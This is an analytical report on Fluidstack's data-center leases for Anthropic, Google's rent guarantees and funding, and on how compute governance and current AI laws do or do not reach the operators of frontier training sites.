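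Abernathy has the highest average rent per megawatt, though much of the gap may come from its longer lease. Rents at both Abernathy and Lake Mariner rise every year, which raises the average more over Abernathy's 25 years than over Lake Mariner's ten. If both rents rose by 3% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the first year's rent would be about $1.55 million per megawatt at Abernathy and $1.62 million at Lake Mariner.

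The last column can also mislead. Google covers only 14% of the rent at Abernathy, but its $1.3 billion backstop equals the full value of the project's notes. At Barber Lake, the backstop matched the first $1.4 billion of notes. *TeraWulf Secures $3 Billion Backing from Google* (Miller, 2025) reports that TeraWulf sought to borrow about $3 billion for Lake Mariner against a $3.2 billion backstop. Google seems to have sized these three guarantees to repay the lenders. The landlord's profit comes mostly from the rent Google does not cover.

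The Barber Lake row leaves out the later expansion and the extension to 20 years. When Fluidstack took the extra capacity in November 2025, Google agreed to a higher termination fee, but the amount is not in Cipher's *Form 8-K*.

Under the terms in the table, Fluidstack would pay an average of about $1.8 billion a year in rent, excluding electricity, once all four campuses are open. Its forecast revenue for 2026 is $660 million. Fluidstack can pay that rent only if it first receives payment from Anthropic or another customer of similar size.

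### Buying out TeraWulf at Abernathy

In July 2026, TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1% stake in the Abernathy joint venture to the group led by Fluidstack. The price is $530 million, to be paid in three installments through April 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Surges on $19B Anthropic AI Lease, $450M Fluidstack JV Exit*. TeraWulf had invested about $450 million, so it stands to make about $80 million, or 18%, on a project that was less than a year old and still under construction.

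Under the original agreement, TeraWulf appointed three of the venture's five managers and Fluidstack appointed two. The sale gives Fluidstack's group control and makes Fluidstack both the tenant and the lead owner of its landlord, so some of the rent will come back to it as profit. But Fluidstack and its partners also take on the cost of delays, which TeraWulf used to share, and a failure at Fluidstack would now hurt both sides of the lease. The price equals almost two-thirds of the equity Fluidstack raised in January 2026, though the other investors will presumably pay part of it.

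### Fluidstack's own money

| Date | Money | Valuation | Status | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By February 2026 | About $25 million of equity in two early rounds | Not published | Reported as closed | Forbes |
| By February 2026 | $10 billion credit line | Not applicable | Reported as secured | Forbes |
| January 2026 | $830 million of equity, led by Situational Awareness | $7.5 billion | Closed | Fluidstack, in July |
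| February 2026 | $100 million from Google | $7.5 billion | Reported talks | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| September 2026 | $1.5 billion of equity, led by Jane Street | $18 billion | Reported as closed | Foreign press, according to Huxiu |
| September 2026 | $5 billion loan from the Pentagon | Not applicable | In talks | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| October 2026 | Amount not published, from Situational Awareness | $40 billion | Reported fundraising | Unnamed report, relayed on X |

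The credit line is by far the largest sum and one of the least documented. SiliconANGLE's *Google could reportedly invest $100M in AI cloud operator Fluidstack* (2026) repeats the Forbes figure and says the money is for data center construction, but doesn't name a lender. A credit line is a limit on borrowing, so Fluidstack may have drawn only part of it.

Fluidstack announced the $830 million round in July but dates it to January (Fluidstack, 2026). Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund, led the round. In February, the *Journal* reported talks with Google at the same $7.5 billion valuation, so Google may have been negotiating to join that round. Fluidstack's announcement does not name Google as an investor.

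Fluidstack's valuation rose 2.4-fold, from $7.5 billion to $18 billion, in up to eight months. Huxiu's report that this took 60 days was misleading because it compared the announcements in July and September, while the first deal dates from January. The Next Web had already reported talks at $18 billion in the spring. The new valuation also includes $1.5 billion of new cash. Without it, the company was worth $16.5 billion, 2.2 times the January figure.

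The $40 billion valuation has much weaker support. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fluidstack Targeted at $40B as Situational Awareness Seeks Investors* (2026) relies on a post on X, which says that the fund, an existing shareholder, was raising money to invest more at that price. That is weaker evidence of Fluidstack's value than a completed sale to a new investor would be.

Fluidstack would use the Pentagon loan to expand American production of data center components and could not spend it on a new data center, according to ServerNews' *Пентагон ведёт переговоры о предоставлении $5 млрд неооблачному стартапу Fluidstack* (2026), which relays the *Journal*'s reporting. The lender would be the Office of Strategic Capital, which finances companies that the Pentagon considers important to national security. The loan would be by far the office's largest. Some of its earlier deals gave the government warrants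 or shares, so the government could also become a part owner of Fluidstack. The interest rate and other terms were still undecided in September.

### Would the guarantees hold in a downturn?

Google's guarantees now extend far beyond Fluidstack. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had signed $48.0 billion of data center backstops by the end of September 2026, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, and had promised another $27.7 billion. If River Bend counts at its full rent, Fluidstack's four leases account for about $13 billion of the signed backstops. That would be roughly three-quarters of the total at the end of 2025 and about a quarter by September.

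One complaint is that outsiders cannot easily add up the risk. Alphabet does not name the tenants or developers it covers, only some backstops include power bills, and Broadcom's guarantees on the chips are separate. Alphabet's guarantees have grown larger per megawatt. In the summer of 2026 its backstops came to $43.8 billion for about 2.4 GW, according to 张, or some $18 million per megawatt. At Lake Mariner the figure is about $9 million.

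*Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes the guarantees as moving risk off the books. Alphabet does record them, but at their fair value, which was only $815 million in the summer. That figure is an estimate of what Google will pay, based on how likely the tenants are to default, when they might default, and how much Google could recover.

An average of this kind does not show whether the losses would happen at the same time. Suppose Google had ten equal guarantees totaling $44 billion, each with a 2% chance of a total loss. The expected loss would be $880 million, close to the recorded value, whether or not the tenants' failures were linked. If the tenants failed independently, the chance of three or more failing would be below one in a thousand. If all ten depended on the same customer and would fail with it, Google would have a 2% chance of losing the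 whole $44 billion.

Google's position is somewhere in between, but much of it depends on Anthropic. Google's executives assess whether the final user, rather than Fluidstack, might default, as 张 reports. Google backs Anthropic's own lease in Kentucky, worth $19 billion over 20 years, according to ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026). It will also guarantee Anthropic's leases from Nexus Data Centers, which is borrowing $15 billion from banks, according to MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026).

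Critics also object that the same companies have several roles. Google supplies the chips, guarantees the rent, holds warrants in two landlords and owns shares in Anthropic. Jane Street, a trading firm, is an investor in Fluidstack and one of its customers, and also owns part of Anthropic, according to Huxiu, which warns that money is circulating among these companies. Anthropic has paying customers of its own, so these ties don't make the demand fake. But an investor in both Fluidstack and Anthropic is less protected than one with holdings in two unrelated companies.

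The best reply to concerns about Google's exposure is that Google can afford it. Alphabet generated $127.1 billion in operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026. If Google had to take over all four Fluidstack leases, the rent would be about $1.8 billion a year, or around 1% of Alphabet's annual operating cash flow at that pace. Google could also sublet the halls or use them itself. Alphabet clearly wants more space, since it has signed $130.5 billion of leases for itself that have not started yet.

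This is convincing if Fluidstack alone fails, but less so in a general AI slump, when Google would have the least use for extra halls and would struggle to find other tenants. Alphabet also has less spare cash than its income suggests. Sean calculates that its capital spending exceeded its operating cash by about $4.8 billion over the same nine months. Google could still pay, but it might have to borrow or cut back its own construction. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, argues that backstops begin to look like ownership if AI revenue comes late, a description that fits the Lake Mariner contract well.

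### Who loses what in a default

Suppose Fluidstack becomes insolvent in 2028, with the Lake Mariner halls full and Anthropic still able to pay. Fluidstack's shareholders would probably lose everything. Google would have to take over the leases for the first two buildings, because they would be in their first six years, so TeraWulf and its lenders would still receive rent. Google would also have to offer any Fluidstack customer with a contract for at least 200 MW up to 12 months' continued access on commercially reasonable terms. Anthropic probably qualifies, so it could keep its computers running for that period, but it would then need a new agreement with Google.

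If Anthropic itself could not pay, the damage would spread much further. Fluidstack would lose its main source of income at every campus and would probably default on all four leases at about the same time. Google would owe rent on unused halls and lose a major buyer of TPUs. Its shares in Anthropic and warrants in the landlords would also fall in value. The owners of the chips would lose their lease payments, though some could turn to Broadcom. TeraWulf's lenders would be among the best protected.

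TeraWulf itself is more exposed to a default late in the lease. After six years, Google could pay the fee and leave. The money would go into an account set up for the lenders, and Fluidstack would owe nothing more. TeraWulf would have an empty building, held by a subsidiary that Google partly owns.

Google's backstop does not cover a building until it is finished. If construction runs far enough behind schedule, Fluidstack may be able to cancel the lease, and TeraWulf has warned investors that this would not trigger the backstop, according to Quiver Quantitative. In November 2026, the last building at Lake Mariner and most of Fluidstack's other capacity were still unfinished and therefore not covered. TeraWulf has promised to fund its projects to completion, and Google has pledged its warrants to the lenders in the meantime. But the value of those warrants depends on TeraWulf's share price,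 which would probably fall if the project failed.

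## What does Fluidstack's role mean for the oversight of frontier AI computing?

Fluidstack runs machines powerful enough to train a frontier AI model, and it could switch them off. But the main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union do not require Fluidstack to check, record or report what a customer is training. Those laws put their duties on the developer, in this case Anthropic.

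### Fluidstack among the neoclouds

| Company | Main chips | Main customers | Buildings | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack | Google TPUs, some Nvidia GPUs | Anthropic | Mostly rented, with a stake in Abernathy | $18 billion (September 2026) |
| CoreWeave | Nvidia GPUs | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta | Mostly rented | Listed on Nasdaq |
| Crusoe | Nvidia GPUs | OpenAI, through Oracle | Develops its own campuses with financial partners | $30.9 billion (September 2026) |
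| Nebius | Nvidia GPUs | Microsoft, Meta | Some owned, some rented | Listed on Nasdaq |

Crusoe is the closest match to Fluidstack in age and ambition. It built the campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its Astra model, and reports more than $140 billion in contracts, according to *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

Fluidstack differs mainly in its chips. Huxiu calls it the first company other than Google publicly known to operate a TPU data center. Such operators may become more common, since Google also has a TPU venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

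Relying on one customer is more common. CoreWeave got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, according to its 2025 prospectus. Fluidstack doesn't publish a similar figure, but it needs Anthropic, or a customer of similar size, to cover its rent.

### The case for regulating through data centers

Under compute governance, governments monitor, regulate or limit AI development through the chips and data centers it requires. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues make the case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a frontier model needs thousands of chips, which use a lot of power and space. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, and inspectors can count them. Only a few companies design and make the best chips. Governments could therefore learn who can train a large model, and could deny chips to anyone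 who breaks the rules.

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues applied this to cloud companies in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argued that a provider could secure its machines, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers do and cut them off if they break the law. It could roughly estimate how much computing a customer uses from the number of chips and the hours they run, without reading the customer's code.

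Fluidstack would know from the number of chips at Lake Mariner that a customer could train a model large enough to fall under California's SB 53, even if it knew nothing about the model itself. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI rates one H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so the 58,000 H100-equivalents in Fluidstack's first building there have a peak of about 1.15 × 10^20 operations per second. If they ran at 40% of that peak, a rate chosen for illustration, they would reach the threshold in about 25 days. All three buildings together, at Epoch AI's projected size, would take about a day and a half.

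The count does not show whether the customer crossed it, because the same chips can answer users' questions, run experiments or train a model. Anthropic also uses computers at Amazon and other providers, so no single provider can add up its total. Outsiders cannot observe how Anthropic divides its computing, but Anthropic disclosed the split for the first half of 2026 because it was selling shares. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in that period and used less than a third of it to serve customers.

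The premise that data centers are hard to move is also becoming less true of small ones. Crusoe makes modular units in its own factories and trucks them to places with spare power. It intends them for serving models, which takes far fewer chips than training. Large training sites still largely fit Sastry and colleagues' description.

Closer checks on how customers use chips will take more work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identified six ways to check how a country uses its AI chips, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It also found that much of the necessary technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

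### Five firms and one training run

Most writing on compute governance assumes a cloud company that owns its machines and deals directly with the developer. At Lake Mariner, at least five firms share that role. The table shows what each could probably do if Anthropic trained a model there. Fluidstack's contract with Anthropic is not public, so the middle columns are inferences from each firm's role.

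| Firm | What it could see | How it could stop the run | Duty to report the run under the AI laws below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, landlord | Power use, who enters the site | Cut the power, probably in breach of the lease | None |
| Fluidstack, operator | Chips in use, hours, faults, network traffic | Shut down servers or the network | None |
| Broadcom, chip seller | Chips delivered | Withhold later deliveries | None |
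| Google, chip designer and guarantor | What it learns from supporting the chips | Withhold support, or take over the lease after a default | None for Anthropic's model |
| Anthropic, developer | The model, its data and its purpose | Stop the job | Yes, in the EU |

A leasing company that owns some of the chips might be a sixth, though it could probably take them back only if someone stopped paying.

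Fluidstack is the best placed of the outside firms to act as a check on Anthropic, but how much it sees depends on whose software manages the servers. If Anthropic uses Fluidstack's Atlas system to assign jobs to machines, Fluidstack could probably see when a job starts and how many chips it uses. If Anthropic runs its own software on bare servers, Fluidstack may see little more than the hardware load. Even the landlord might guess when Anthropic is training a model, because chips training one model work in step and their power use tends to rise and fall together.

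Fluidstack might be able to stop a run without having the right to. It depends on Anthropic for most of its income and would risk its business by switching off machines on a suspicion. A legal duty to act would also protect Fluidstack, since it could tell Anthropic that it had no choice.

Anthropic may simplify the arrangement by involving fewer firms. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic leases the planned Kentucky site directly and that its listing documents show plans to set up its own data centers. That would make it easier to say who is responsible, but if Anthropic also ran the machines, no independent operator would keep a second set of records.

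### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models. The largest must publish a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fluidstack has its headquarters in New York and runs computers there, but it does not develop frontier models, so neither law imposes duties on it as an operator.

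Suppose an intruder breaks into servers at Lake Mariner and tampers with a Claude model. Fluidstack's staff might notice first. If the break-in met the legal definition of a critical incident, Anthropic would have to report it, but Fluidstack would have to tell Anthropic only if their contract required it. A data breach law might also apply if the servers held personal data, but its purpose would be to protect the people whose data it was.

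The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a report on training itself. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken, or will take, more than 10^25 operations. The developer must also document the computing used and protect the physical infrastructure the model runs on. Anthropic sells Claude in Europe, so these rules can indirectly affect an American data center. Anthropic would have to contract with Fluidstack for suitable security, but Fluidstack itself has no obligations to the Commission under these provisions.

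The United States came close to giving data center operators reporting duties of their own. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second. The reports had to include the cluster's location and total computing power. By Epoch AI's estimate, Fluidstack's first building at Lake Mariner would have been just above that threshold. But it might have been unclear whether Fluidstack, Anthropic or the owner of the chips "possessed" the cluster. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

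California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring the operator of a cluster of that size to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, ask whether they planned to train one, keep records and be able to shut their work down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53 left those duties out.

American export controls apply to Fluidstack, as they do to any American company, but they concern foreign countries. Fluidstack may need a license to send advanced chips abroad. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned cloud providers that they may also need a license if they know a customer is training a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. None of this requires Fluidstack to examine ordinary work by an American customer at an American site. The customer-identification rule the department proposed in January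 2024 covered only foreign customers, so it would not apply to Anthropic even if it took effect as written.

Members of Congress had put forward three major frontier AI proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Their main duties would fall on developers. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and a regulator with that power might well want operators' records.

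*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Under such a law, New York could still put duties on the operators of sites like Lake Mariner. The federal government could also act by contract, for example by attaching reporting conditions to the Pentagon loan Fluidstack has been discussing.

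### How much outsiders can see

Most of what the public knows about Fluidstack's sites comes from disclosures required by laws unrelated to AI. Fluidstack's landlords TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 are publicly traded, so they must tell investors about large leases. Their filings reveal more about Fluidstack's US data centers than its own do, because Fluidstack is private. Data centers also need air-pollution permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often give the generators' size and number.

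Satellite images also make it possible to check on data centers without a company's consent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argued that large sites are hard to hide because they need so much cooling equipment. Epoch AI's database then covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing. By 3 December 2026, it covered an estimated 46% of the computing in operation, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%.

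Epoch AI leaves out part of the remaining 54% by choice, because it gives priority to the largest sites and mostly excludes those that opened before 2024. It also says that many sites below 100 MW may go unnoticed, and that standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling units outside. Fluidstack's one finished building at Lake Mariner is only about 42 MW, but it is easy to find because it stands on a large campus whose owner publishes figures. A similar building owned by a private landlord might not be easy to find.

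Epoch AI says it sometimes cannot tell who uses a data center it has located, or how much of it they use, because the contracts are often secret. On its Lake Mariner page, it describes Anthropic only as a likely user. A regulator could find out by asking Fluidstack, if it had the power to demand an answer.

Construction time gives outside observers some warning before a large data center is running. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. If Fluidstack meets its target of building a 250 MW data center within six months of breaking ground, observers could have as little as six months' warning of a site that size.

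### Building fast and pacing AI

Fluidstack presents speed as a political mission. It says on its website that "whichever ideology builds the infrastructure the fastest is the ideology that will endure," and that AI should value free speech, individual liberties and institutions that correct their own errors. In its funding announcement, the company said that whoever deploys frontier computing fastest will decide whether AI expands or shrinks human freedom. It wants to deploy hundreds of gigawatts within five years.

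Fluidstack can decide where the computers are located and who rents them, but Anthropic decides how Claude behaves. So American data centers would help spread democratic values only if their tenants built those values into their models and someone could hold the tenants to it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument about the AI race before investing in Fluidstack. His 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, predicted enormous computing clusters and argued that the United States should build them at home and stay ahead of China. He also called for much tighter security at AI laboratories and expected the government to take a leading role, neither of which is part of Fluidstack's short mission statement. His hedge fund, named after the essays, led Fluidstack's January 2026 round, so it now profits if investors believe the forecast. The fund is also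 a shaky backer. It lost most of its value in July 2026 and sold its portfolio to the trading firm Citadel before returning with a $400 million bet, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic, Fluidstack's largest customer, has called for slower AI development. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed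 the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

There is a good case that fast building undermines this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that current trends, "given enough compute", point to a system that can design its successor. Tom's Hardware concludes from Anthropic's account that computing capacity is the real limit on runaway AI. If so, every building Fluidstack finishes early loosens that limit. When Anthropic (2025) announced the Fluidstack sites, Amodei said they would help the company build more capable systems. In October 2026, between Amodei's two essays, The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* described Anthropic as pressing its partners to speed up $530 billion of leased data centers.

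Anthropic's contracts would also give it a strong reason to keep Fluidstack's four campuses in use. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and some of its power deals run for 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Once the campuses are open, leaving them idle for six weeks would waste about $210 million in rent alone.

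But the data centers could be used for work other than training. Amodei's plan limits how quickly a company uses one model to build a stronger one, and it leaves room for more data centers. According to The Information, Anthropic is in a hurry because servers running its products could be very profitable. The same machines could also run safety tests. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, which is close to Fluidstack's argument. A larger American lead in computing might make it safer to slow down. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that a slower and smoother path will be faster in the end.

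I find the second case sound in principle, but it depends on how Anthropic uses the extra capacity, and so far most of its computing has gone to research and development. Its waiting period is also voluntary. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that the company calling for restraint is also the one in the lead.

Outside evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that could answer this objection, because they would see what Anthropic trains at every site. But they would still rely largely on Anthropic to show them everything. They could compare Anthropic's account with Fluidstack's records of chips and hours, but no law now in force gives them a right to those records.
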